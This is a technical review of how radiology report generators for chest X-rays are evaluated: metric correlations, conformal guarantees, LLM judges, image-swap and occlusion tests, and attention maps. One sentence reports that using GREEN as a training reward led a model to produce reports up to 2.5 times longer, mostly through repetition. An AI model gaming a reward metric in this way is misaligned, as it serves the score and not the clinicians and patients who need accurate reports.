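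The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma wrote ten reports for each of 293 studies, one per patient, from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. Its inputs were the frontal image, any lateral image, and the indication or history. Two board-certified radiologists had time to grade the generated reports for 97 of the studies, or 970 reports. They graded the 97 original reports in the same way.

The grading criteria, called CLARITY, cover 12 categories: the diaphragm, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, the mediastinum, the heart's outline, congestion, pneumonia, lung opacity, bones, soft tissue, the abdomen, and foreign material. Atelectasis has no category and would presumably count as a lung opacity. For each category, the radiologist decides whether it is relevant for the patient and whether the report is correct, incorrect or missing something. A report is admissible if it is correct in every relevant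 category, so it can miss an irrelevant bone change but not a relevant pneumothorax.

By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports and only 67 of the 97 original reports were admissible. Yet the automatic scores used all the original reports as the reference, including the 30 (31%) that were not admissible.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested 14 versions of automatic scores. For each study, they averaged a score over the ten reports and compared it with the share of the ten that were admissible. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation across the 97 studies for the main scores, with the sign of RadCliQ reversed so that higher is always better:

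| Score | Correlation with admissibility | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| RaTE-Score | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

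RaTE-Score compares medical terms by meaning. An older version of RadCliQ had a correlation of 0.476, and the correlations for five variants of FORTE, a keyword-based score, ranged from 0.135 to 0.432.

GREEN probably did best because it counts only significant errors, much as CLARITY does. CheXbert F1 had no detectable relationship with the radiologists' judgment. The correlation is slightly negative, but its confidence interval includes zero, so it doesn't show that higher scores mean worse reports. CheXbert similarity did much better even though it uses the same software, so part of the problem seems to be that CheXbert F1 reduces each report to a short list of positive labels.

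BERTScore did better than RadGraph F1 even though it barely changes when errors are inserted into a report. One likely reason is that many normal studies have stock wording in both reports, which raises BERTScore, and generators also make fewer mistakes on normal studies. A score can therefore reflect how easy a case is to report without detecting missed findings.

These correlations are across studies, so they don't show how well a score works for choosing the best of ten reports for one patient, or the better of two generators. The results also come from one generator and one hospital's data, and the 97 studies were not a random sample. The finding about CheXbert F1 is still serious, because much of the research on omissions relies on that score.

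### Why a conformal guarantee covers only its own score

Conformal prediction attaches a statistical guarantee to a set of outputs. Here, the generator writes several reports for one X-ray, and the set must be large enough that it usually contains an acceptable one.

In the simplest version, a developer takes n past studies and notes how many reports each one needed before an acceptable one appeared. The developer sorts these n numbers and picks the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated failure rate. With 99 studies and α = 0.30, that is the 70th. If the 70th number is 5, the system shows five reports for every new patient. As long as new patients resemble past ones, a new patient's number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order, so

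P(the set contains at least one acceptable report) ≥ 1 − α

The numbers in the sorted list depend entirely on what the developer counted as acceptable. If the developer used software to judge reports by CheXbert F1, the guarantee is only that the set will usually contain a report with a good CheXbert F1. A radiologist might still reject every report in the set.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues first tried requiring every CheXbert label to match the original report, but too few reports qualified. They then accepted any report with an F1 of at least 0.4. This threshold is low, since a report that mentions only one of four findings, with no false alarms, has an F1 of 0.4.

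They set the rule on 196 studies and checked it against the radiologists' grades for the other 97. The target was for 70% of the sets to contain an admissible report. SCOPE-Gen produced sets of about five reports, and 67% to 68% of the sets contained an admissible one. CLM reached 75% to 76% but needed nearly all ten reports. With only 97 studies, SCOPE-Gen's small shortfall could be chance, so it doesn't prove that the guarantee failed in practice, but nothing in the method would have prevented a much larger gap.

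The sets were also of little practical use. A radiologist would have to compare five drafts, with about one chance in three that none was acceptable. When the researchers raised the required F1 to 0.6, neither method could meet the 70% target with any set. In one configuration, the sets contained all ten reports, and for 23% of studies none was admissible.

### Whether judges notice omissions and grade severity correctly

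A good judge has to flag serious errors and accept harmless differences. *ReEvalMed* (2025) provides 400 pairs of reports for testing both, 200 with a clinically significant error and 200 with only a harmless change. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, ran 11 scores and eight language models on them:

| Score or judge | Serious errors flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
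| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |

CRIMSON is a newer judge that weights errors by severity. Numeric scores need a cutoff, and the researchers chose the one that gave the most balanced result on these same pairs. Random numbers would score about 50% in both columns. BLEU's 19% means it usually rated reports with serious errors above harmless rewordings, as in the atelectasis example.

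Most of the language models had the opposite fault and treated harmless changes as serious errors. GPT-5.1 caught nearly every serious error but also flagged more than half of the harmless changes. Asking the models to find differences before grading them raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless changes to 69.5% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.0% to 51.0%. An overly strict judge can make a safe generator with an unfamiliar style look dangerous to a hospital.

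Radiologists who audited *RadMatch* found the same tendency. RadMatch splits both reports into single findings, matches them, and has a language model grade the differences. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. But they downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had called significant. They upgraded only ten errors. Radiologists also disagree with each other about severity. On a CT benchmark in the same project, their agreement (tau) was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for significant ones.

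The most direct way to test whether an LLM judge detects omissions is to remove findings from reports. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to alter reports on several types of scan so that each had one to three false findings or one to three missing ones. Three judging methods, all using GPT-4.1 mini, tracked the number of false findings well, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.91. For missing findings, tau was only 0.74 to 0.75. When a report lacked more than one finding, all the judges tested counted too few omissions, so a generator that leaves out three findings at once would look better than it is.

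The gap may be smaller for the errors that generators actually make. On 148 chest X-ray studies where experts had counted the errors in generated reports, the judges' agreement with the experts was similar for false and missing findings, with a tau of 0.52 to 0.59 for both. Most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six, which would make the difference between a good generator and a bad one look smaller than it is.

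Newer or more elaborate judges are not necessarily better. Bologna and colleagues found that FineRadScore and CRIMSON mostly agreed with experts less well than GREEN did, although both outperformed GREEN on the ReEvalMed pairs. Giving Claude Opus more room to reason lowered its agreement from 0.449 to 0.200. In the tests of RadMatch, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as open models that run on a hospital's own computers. With these open models, reports never leave the hospital, and the hospital can keep using the same version so that scores from different months remain comparable.

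### Which scores to use

During development, the most useful measure is a judge that lists each missed and each unsupported finding, as RadMatch does. Developers can then look up the errors behind a change in the score. CheXbert labels are still useful for quickly checking sensitivity for each finding, as long as a separate check covers whether the report confuses left and right.

No decision should rest on BLEU, BERTScore or CheXbert F1 alone. GREEN is a better single number, but even with a correlation of 0.700, many unacceptable reports can score well. A score also becomes less trustworthy once developers train a model on it. The RadMatch paper cites a project in which using GREEN as the training reward favored reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. The final evaluation should therefore rely on a score that was not used in training, and radiologists should look at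 the images before anyone decides to release the system.

Before relying on any judge, a hospital can test it on its own reports. Fifty reference reports are enough to start. Staff make four altered copies of each report. The first leaves out one finding, the second leaves out two, the third puts a finding on the wrong side, and the fourth is reworded without changing the meaning. Comparing each copy with the original, the judge should count one omission, two omissions, one location error and no errors, respectively. The test takes little time to repeat whenever the judge or its instructions change.

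Omissions and false alarms also need separate scores, because F1 weights them equally. Suppose a test set contains 100 findings. Generator A reports 60 of them with 20 false alarms, and generator B reports 80 with 60 false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.67, but A misses 40 findings and B misses 20. If a miss is weighted 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, A's weighted error total is 780 and B's is 440. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, gives separate scores for missed, wrong and unsupported findings alongside its combined score. For chest X-rays, missed findings can also be counted by urgency, side and lung zone, using the same categories as the test set.

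## Testing whether the report depends on the image

A report generator can score well while using little information from the X-ray, because sentences describing normal findings are correct for most patients. The review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) lists a 2021 paper by Babar and colleagues whose title states that encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray reports "perform no better than unconditioned baselines", meaning models that write without using the image.

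Medical question sets have the same weakness. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on six sets of multiple-choice questions with medical images. Accuracy averaged 62.63% with the image and 53.96% without it, so models could get most of the score from the text alone.

The direct test is to change the image, keep everything else fixed and compare the outputs. If the change reverses the correct answer but the output stays the same, the output did not depend on what changed. Attention maps are weaker evidence because they show where the model placed weight, but not whether a different image would have changed its output.

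Counting how often a generator repeats its most frequent report is a useful check that needs no altered images. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did this for chest CT. Two generators that received image features directly still produced template reports, and their sensitivity stayed low even for patients with many findings. A hospital can make the same count on its own test set in minutes. Identical reports are unsurprising for normal studies but should be rare for abnormal ones.

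### Ways to change the image

- Patient swap: replace the X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient has the same label for the finding, the answer should stay the same. If the label is the opposite, the answer should change.
- Occlusion: black out the region where a radiologist marked the finding. As a control, black out an equally large region elsewhere.
- Removal: send the text without any image, to see what the model answers by default.
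- Noise or an unrelated photograph: send a picture that contains no medical information.

### Eight systems and 2,548 questions

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) applies all of these interventions to eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. The study tests question answering, not report writing. Each question about a finding names it, whereas a report generator has to notice the finding without being prompted.

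Five of the systems receive the image and the question, and two language models receive only the question. The remaining system, a simple classifier built on the image encoder RAD-DINO, receives only the image.

The 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three sources. For 452, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, so the correct answer is always yes. Another 1,400 cover 13 findings, with 50 cases that have the finding and 50 that don't for each, plus 100 normal studies. The other 696 ask whether a sentence describes the X-ray, and 576 of those sentences contain a deliberate error.

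The swap measures use only questions about findings that the system answered correctly on the original X-ray:

- Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR): the percentage of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- Opposite-label flip rate (OFR): the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.
- Swap specificity premium (SSP): how many more answers change when the label changes than when only the patient does.

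SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 1,249 of these questions correctly. Under a same-label swap, 23.9% of those answers (about 299) changed although the correct answer had not. Under an opposite-label swap, 53.5% (about 668) changed, and the other 581 or so stayed the same even though the correct answer had reversed. The premium is 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6 percentage points.

A model that always gives the same answer has a premium of zero. A model that changes its answers at random also has a premium of zero, because it changes equally many answers under both swaps. A perfect reader would have a premium of 100.

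| System | Receives | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
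| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The classifier's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding is present.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model that receives the image, answered "Yes" every time. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. MedGemma-27B-text received no X-rays but was more accurate than both.

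The text-only model did best on the 452 questions where the finding was present. It answered yes to nearly everything, so it scored 91.8% on these questions, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B on the ones both models answered. A test set of only positive cases can therefore rank a model that receives no image above one that uses the image.

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared the systems on 1,976 questions that require the image, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points, and MedGemma-1.5-4B beat it by only 4.6. When they repeated the swap test on another 1,380 questions from CheXpert, every system fell into the same category as before: using the image, ignoring it, or changing answers without following the label.

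Swaps are a better test than removal or noise, because a drop in accuracy after removal mostly reflects a model's default answer. When the image was noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that used the X-ray answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer these questions, while Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64.3% of its correct answers.

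### Atelectasis and the marked region

The pooled figures obscure a weakness on atelectasis. When the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that used the image changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation. On atelectasis, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%, so a correct answer about atelectasis from one of those three is almost no evidence that it detected the condition in the image.

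Lotfinia and colleagues tested occlusion on the 452 cases with boxes by covering the marked region with a black rectangle. The share of correct answers that changed, called the causal grounding rate, was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Covering an equal region elsewhere, usually the mirrored position on the other side of the chest, changed 15.3% of correct answers. The difference of 18.2 points is the grounding specificity premium. The premium rose to 27.9 points when the control rectangle was in a corner of the image, so an easy control makes a model look better grounded.

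With the mirrored control, the premium was 19.8 points for Gemma-4-26B, 4.0 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.5 for the RAD-DINO classifier. Despite this low result, the classifier had the largest swap premium, so it clearly uses the image. It probably draws on much more than the marked spot, such as other findings, devices or the type of film.

Covering the marked region changed at most 4.0% of correct answers about lung opacity. For atelectasis, it changed 27.3% of Gemma-4-26B's 33 correct answers and none of the other models'. Bedside films may also be a problem, since Gemma-4-26B changed 21.0% of its correct answers on AP films, compared with 72.1% on standard PA films, though the two groups also had different mixes of findings.

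For comparison, two board-certified radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, against 50.0% to 73.0% for the systems. When a black rectangle covered the marked region, one radiologist changed 38.4% of correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems that used the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, since the rest of the film often contains enough to answer correctly. The boxes marking the regions are also imprecise. Two radiologists rated 120 of them, and one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did.

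Lotfinia and colleagues also had all three radiologists in the study read 80 cases, chosen by how well four of the models had answered them. The finding was present in all 80, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes, while the radiologists scored 58.8% to 81.3%.

A model's confidence cannot replace these tests. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 82.3% confidence in correct answers that changed in the rectangle test and 93.5% in those that did not.

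### Shortcuts through text and wires

A finding in a report may also come from text supplied with the image. Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, swapped the images in 3,199 cases and asked MedGemma-27B to answer 14 questions about each case. Swapping the image changed 20.94% of the model's answers when it had only the image and the question, but only 4.26% when it also had the original study's report. In a smaller test with one question per case, warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

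Many of those answers did not need to change, because the swap altered the finding's label in only about a fifth of the trials. The gap between the two conditions is still convincing because both used the same images. Atelectasis was again an exception. Even without the report, only 4.63% of answers about it changed, because the model answered yes for nearly every patient.

The supplied report described the same X-ray study, so it contained most of the answers. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested misleading text. It kept the X-ray fixed in 240 cases and rewrote the indication, the earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest a different finding. Averaged across ten models, this changed 45.6% to 78.1% of the answers that had been correct from the image alone, depending on the type of text. About three-quarters of the new answers named the suggested finding. But no model got more than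 35.8% right from the image alone, so many of the correct answers that changed may have been lucky guesses.

The image can also contain shortcuts. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied partly on pacemaker wires and ECG leads. Both are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill, so a report generator that depends on them may do worst on patients whose disease no one yet suspects.

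### Tests of free-text reports

Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, apply occlusion to report writing itself. They took two collections with marked regions, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, and gave each box a CheXpert label. They then compared the findings in reports on clean images with those in reports on images with particular regions hidden. The benchmark separates two failures:

- Direct shortcut: the report still mentions a finding after its visual evidence is gone.
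- Contextual shortcut: the report loses a finding when the rectangle hides other disease, although the finding's own region is intact.

Tests for contextual shortcuts are the most directly relevant to omissions, because they can show that a model relies on an effusion to report atelectasis and so may miss atelectasis when there is no effusion. If hiding an effusion on the right also removes atelectasis at the left base from the report, the model was partly inferring the atelectasis from the effusion.

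Ruffini and colleagues tested eight vision-language models and found that shortcut use varied substantially between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on clean images were not necessarily the best grounded in the image, so a leaderboard position can't replace this test.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints*, gave an all-black image to seven report generators, including their own, RadCarve. RGRG is the region-by-region system of Tanida and colleagues. CheXbert counted the kinds of finding in each report:

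| Generator | Sentences | Findings called present or possible | Findings only denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 36 | 3 | 4 |
| ChEX | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| R2Gen-Mamba | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PriorRG | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MAIRA-2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| RGRG | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| RadCarve | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Given a black image, CURE wrote "There is a new left lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia." For judging omissions, denials (statements that a finding is absent) are more worrying. MAIRA-2 wrote about as many sentences as it does for a real X-ray and ruled out two kinds of finding that a black image cannot show. RadCarve wrote only one sentence, but it compared the image with an earlier study that did not exist. This test used a single image unlike anything the models had trained on, so it gives no error rate for real X-rays, but it does show that a generator can write a denial without visual evidence.

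Later sentences in a report may depend on the image less than earlier ones. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian (2026), in which the advantage of a real image over a blank one shrank as the model received more of the preceding report. Findings that usually come late in a report could therefore be more likely to be missed.

The clearest patient-swap test for free-text reports comes from brain MRI. *BrainDiff* (Patel and Liu, 2026) describes a generator that receives a patient's current and earlier scans, along with the earlier report, and reports what has changed. Its RadGraph score was 0.384 with the patient's own scans and 0.345 with another patient's, so it kept about 90% of its score after the swap. With the image input set to zero, the score was 0.322. Blanking the images would therefore have put their contribution at 0.062, although using the correct patient's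 scans instead of another patient's raised the score by only 0.039.

Patel and Liu also found that measured reliance on the images rose with each early training stage they added, while report quality stayed essentially the same. They trained the model to do worse when given the wrong patient's earlier scans and withheld the earlier report in 30% of training steps. Together, these changes increased reliance by about 47%.

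### A protocol for the lung bases

No published test covers lung-base findings in free-text reports in enough detail, but a hospital can build one from the same interventions. It needs films on which one base is clear and the panel saw atelectasis, consolidation or an effusion at the other without needing CT. It also needs films on which both bases are clear.

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and the accompanying text, and turn off random sampling if possible. Run each original film twice. Any difference between the two reports is background variation.
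2. Black out the affected base completely, including the lung behind the heart and the part hidden by the diaphragm. *CWCD* (2026), which masks regions to guide report writing, recommends full over partial masking because faint traces could still inform the model.
3. On a fresh copy, black out the clear base instead.
4. Mirror the original film from left to right.
5. Swap in other patients' films of the same view, while keeping the first patient's indication and any earlier report. Repeat without the earlier report.
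6. Compare the reports sentence by sentence. Mark each statement about a lung base as unchanged in meaning, missing, reversed, moved to another side or level, or hedged.

For a film with left basal atelectasis that the generator reported correctly, the results should look like this:

| Image supplied | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Left base blacked out | Atelectasis disappears, or the report calls the base unreadable | "Left basal atelectasis" or "The lungs are clear" |
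| Right base blacked out | Left atelectasis stays | Left atelectasis disappears |
| Mirrored film | Atelectasis and heart both move to the right | Atelectasis disappears |
| Another patient with left basal atelectasis | Atelectasis stays on the left | Atelectasis disappears |
| Another patient with right basal atelectasis | Atelectasis moves to the right | Atelectasis stays on the left |
| Another patient with clear bases | Atelectasis disappears | Atelectasis stays |

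Mirroring is the hardest of these to interpret. It moves the heart, the stomach bubble and the side marker along with the atelectasis, so the film could show a patient with reversed organs or be the wrong way round. If a model still writes "left", that is not clearly a mistake, because "left" is correct if the film is the wrong way round. Swapping in an image from a patient with atelectasis on the other side is a better test of laterality, because the heart stays in its normal position.

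Patient swaps add information only when the generator also receives text. If the image is its only input, a swap is the same as running the generator on the second patient, so occlusion is the more useful test.

The swap premium can also be calculated for reports. Suppose a generator correctly reports left basal atelectasis on 60 films. When each film is swapped for another with the same label, 48 reports (80%) keep the finding and 12 (20%) lose it. When each is swapped for a film with clear bases, 42 reports (70%) lose it. The premium is the difference between the two loss rates, 70 − 20 = 50 percentage points. With only 60 films, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% alone runs from about 57% to 80%, so small differences between generators could be due to chance.

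That calculation starts from findings the generator reported, so it leaves out every omission. The reverse swap covers omissions by starting with films on which both bases are clear and the report correctly says so, then replacing them with films that show basal atelectasis. Each report that still describes the bases as clear contains an omission. If the omission disappears when the generator no longer receives the earlier report, the text of that earlier report was overriding the image.

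### How far to trust altered images

Blacking out part of an image may change the report simply because a black rectangle is unlike anything in ordinary training data. Blacking out the clear lung base gives an estimate of this effect. If the report then omits the finding on the other side, or its sentences about the collarbones change, the generator is reacting to the rectangle itself. This control is imperfect when disease affects both lungs, because the mirrored region may also contain evidence.

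Swapped films are real X-rays, but they can differ from the originals in more than the finding, such as the view. Lotfinia and colleagues did not match views in their main analysis. On the 680 questions where the views happened to match, the premium for the systems that used the image was 16.1 to 33.5 points, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. Some of the apparent response to disease may therefore have been a response to the view.

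Realistic editing could avoid both problems by changing only the finding. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that edits a chest X-ray according to a written instruction. Its developers used the edited films to expose shortcuts in diagnostic classifiers. Training the classifiers on both real and edited films reduced the shortcuts and improved detection. An editing model can make unintended changes, so a radiologist should check that each film shows only the intended one.

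A generator can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. In the 200-case comparison with radiologists, the systems that used the image answered yes for 40% to 49% of the patients who did not have the finding.

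## What attention maps can and cannot show

An attention map is a heatmap of how much weight the model gave each part of the X-ray while producing a given word. Unlike methods that alter the image, it doesn't require running the generator again for every change. Developers often print these maps beside generated reports. The weights are weak evidence of what led the model to write a word, even though a bright patch over the left lung base makes the words "left basal atelectasis" look well founded. And because each map is tied to a word in the report, a finding the report never mentions has no map.

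### How cross-attention weighs the image

Cross-attention is the step in which a language model draws on the image while it writes. Hou, Kaissis and colleagues (2021), in *RATCHET*, describe a report generator that uses it. In general, the model does the following for each new token:

1. It turns its current state, which reflects the text so far, into a vector called the query, q.
2. It turns each image patch i into two vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
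3. It compares the query with each key to get a score, sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
5. It adds up the values in proportion to their weights, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and uses the result to help choose the next token.

Suppose an image has only three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A heatmap would show the first patch as the brightest.

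Scores of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same weights. The map therefore shows which patch matched the query best, but not whether any patch matched it well. The weights must add up to 1 even if nothing in the image is relevant.

Newer vision-language models such as MAIRA-2 put visual tokens and words into one sequence, so some of the attention weight goes to earlier words. A heatmap made by rescaling only the visual tokens' weights can look the same whether those tokens received 60% of the total weight or 2%.

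### From weights to a heatmap

A model computes these weights many times for each token. RATCHET has six layers with eight attention "heads" each, which makes 48 sets of weights. Its maps show the average of the eight heads in the last layer. Other researchers average over several layers or use attention rollout, which combines the layers to approximate how information passes through the model.

Averaging across heads can hide how their weights differ. If one head gives the three patches weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the average is 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. The heatmap then has two equal peaks, although each head had only one.

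Software then stretches the grid of weights over the X-ray. RATCHET's grid is only 7 by 7, so on an image 40 cm wide, each cell is nearly 6 cm wide. Smoothing makes the heatmap look much finer, but the heatmap still can't outline a thin line of atelectasis.

The color scale also affects what a reader sees in an attention map. Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman (2022) first rescale each head's weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then replace each rescaled weight a with exp(1 − 1/a). A patch with a rescaled weight of 0.5 appears at 37% of full brightness, and one with 0.2 at only 2%. This makes the peaks easier to see but hides much of the weight outside them. Rescaling also gives every map a bright spot, even when the original weights are almost equal.

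### How saliency maps differ

Gradient-based saliency maps show how sensitive an output, such as a classifier's score for atelectasis, is to different parts of the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes how much that score would change if each of the network's internal feature channels changed slightly. It averages these gradients over the image to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero, so the bright areas are those that pushed the score up.

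An attention weight does not measure how much an image patch affects the output. A patch with a high weight may have a value vector that barely affects the next word, or one that makes the model less likely to report the finding. And because the image encoder mixes information between patches, a patch highlighted at the lung base may reflect evidence from elsewhere in the image.

Unlike a report generator, a classifier gives every film a score for atelectasis, so a saliency map for atelectasis is available even when the classifier missed it.

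A saliency map does not always provide evidence beyond the classifier's score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that some classifiers average their features over the whole image before scoring. For these classifiers, the class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, is only the score broken down by position.

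### Heatmaps as evidence in papers on report generators

Papers on report generators have mostly used attention maps as illustrations. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) printed maps for individual words and found that they roughly matched the location of the disease or body part. When a word followed a negation, as in "no pneumothorax", the map tended to cover the rest of the image instead of the relevant region. Liu, Hsu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may be checking the rest of the film before ruling out disease, but there may also have been no useful region for it to attend to. Despite its plausible maps, the model included only 24% of the findings in the original reports.

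RATCHET's attention maps peaked over the heart for the word "enlargement" and over the pacemaker for "pacer device". Hou and colleagues concluded that the maps highlight the region responsible for each word, but they did not test this by changing the image. One example report gives "left upper lung" where the radiologist wrote "left mid-to-lower lung".

*Intensive Vision-guided Network for Radiology Report Generation* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares heatmaps and reports from four models. In one case, the radiologist had described patchy opacities at the lung bases that probably reflected atelectasis. The researchers' model reported the opacities, and the other three omitted them. The researchers say their model produced better heatmaps as well as better reports. But a heatmap can't show why the other three reports omitted the opacities. The image encoder may have lost them, or the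 language model may have received the information but assigned a higher probability to a sentence describing a normal finding.

Zheng and colleagues also showed a case in which their model missed overinflated lungs that one of the older models reported. They suggest that their model focused on the inside of the chest rather than its outline. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they would have had to alter the image or the model to test it.

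The case study by Nicolson and colleagues is more revealing because the generated report wrongly denies a finding. The radiologist had reported mild congestion of the lung vessels. The generated report said the vessels were not engorged, even though one attention head gave some weight to them when the model wrote "vasculature". The same report correctly said that a pacemaker lead ended in the right atrium, although none of the heads shown gave weight to that lead when the model wrote "atrium". Whether a map covers the right place therefore does not reliably show whether the sentence is correct.

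Selected maps still appear as evidence. *RIHA* (2026) cites heatmaps for a few keywords as proof of "precise localization".

### Left, right and "That's the Wrong Lung!"

*That's the Wrong Lung!* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2022) tests whether attention maps follow the text at all, using GLoRIA, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an X-ray. GLoRIA doesn't write reports, but it uses a softmax to weight image regions for each word, much as a report generator does.

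The first test compared the attention maps with boxes from a set of 1,000 manually checked images and reports. The boxes mark the body regions that each sentence refers to. A random point inside the boxes had a higher attention weight than a random point outside them about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For sentences about only one lung, the figure was 65%. This test is lenient because the box often covers a whole lung when the finding occupies one corner of it.

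A radiologist then rated the maps for 50 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5. They averaged 3.1 for how much of the relevant region the map covered, 1.8 for how much of the highlighted area was relevant, and 1.7 for how intuitive the map was. On the second of these ratings, a score of 2 means 20% to 40% of the highlighted area was relevant.

In the most important test, the researchers swapped "left" and "right" in the sentences and kept the original boxes. If the map followed the sentence, its weight would move to the other lung and overlap much less with the boxes, but the overlap barely fell. Replacing the sentence with one from another patient's report also made almost no difference. Overlap fell clearly only when the researchers replaced the boxes with those from another image. GLoRIA's maps evidently depended mostly on the image and hardly at all on the words.

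Better matching between image and text did not guarantee better maps. After McInerney and colleagues retrained GLoRIA on different data, it picked the correct sentence out of two for 83% of images, up from 70%, but its maps' agreement with the boxes fell from 69% to 56%. Training on 30 examples with marked regions raised agreement to 64%. Letting the model place its weight on no part of the image produced the maps that the radiologist found most intuitive. Both of these versions also responded more to the left–right swap.

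This result comes from one older model, with one radiologist rating the maps, so it may not hold for every current generator. Mall and colleagues report that the heatmap of Harrison.Rad 1.5 changes when the question changes from pneumothorax to rib fractures. Changing only the side would be a harder test, and it is easy to run on any system that provides maps. A map that does not move when "left" becomes "right" is useless for checking laterality.

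### How often maps point to the right place

The usual measure of localization is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of the map falls inside the region that a radiologist marked. Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *XBENCH*, used it on seven models that match images with text, across 12,601 cases and 36 findings. Their best model, CARZero, had these hit rates on three of the datasets:

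| Finding | ChestX-ray14 | CheXDet-10 | CheXlocalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 99% | not tested | 87% |
| Consolidation | not tested | 81% | 38% |
| Pleural effusion | 60% | 71% | 23% |
| Atelectasis | 51% | 67% | 14% |
| Mass | 66% | 64% | not tested |
| Nodule | 24% | 23% | not tested |
| Pneumothorax | 43% | 36% | 18% |

Differences in size explain part of this pattern. A map that always peaked over the heart would score close to 100% for enlarged hearts without detecting anything, while a nodule or the thin rim of a pneumothorax is a small target. Scores also depend on how radiologists mark findings. CheXlocalize uses close outlines instead of boxes, which probably explains some of the drop for atelectasis from 67% to 14%.

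Among the seven models, those that recognized disease better also located it better (R² = 0.92). This relationship did not hold for small findings such as nodules and pneumothorax, which the models often recognized without locating them. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with a good detection score will produce accurate attention maps for these findings.

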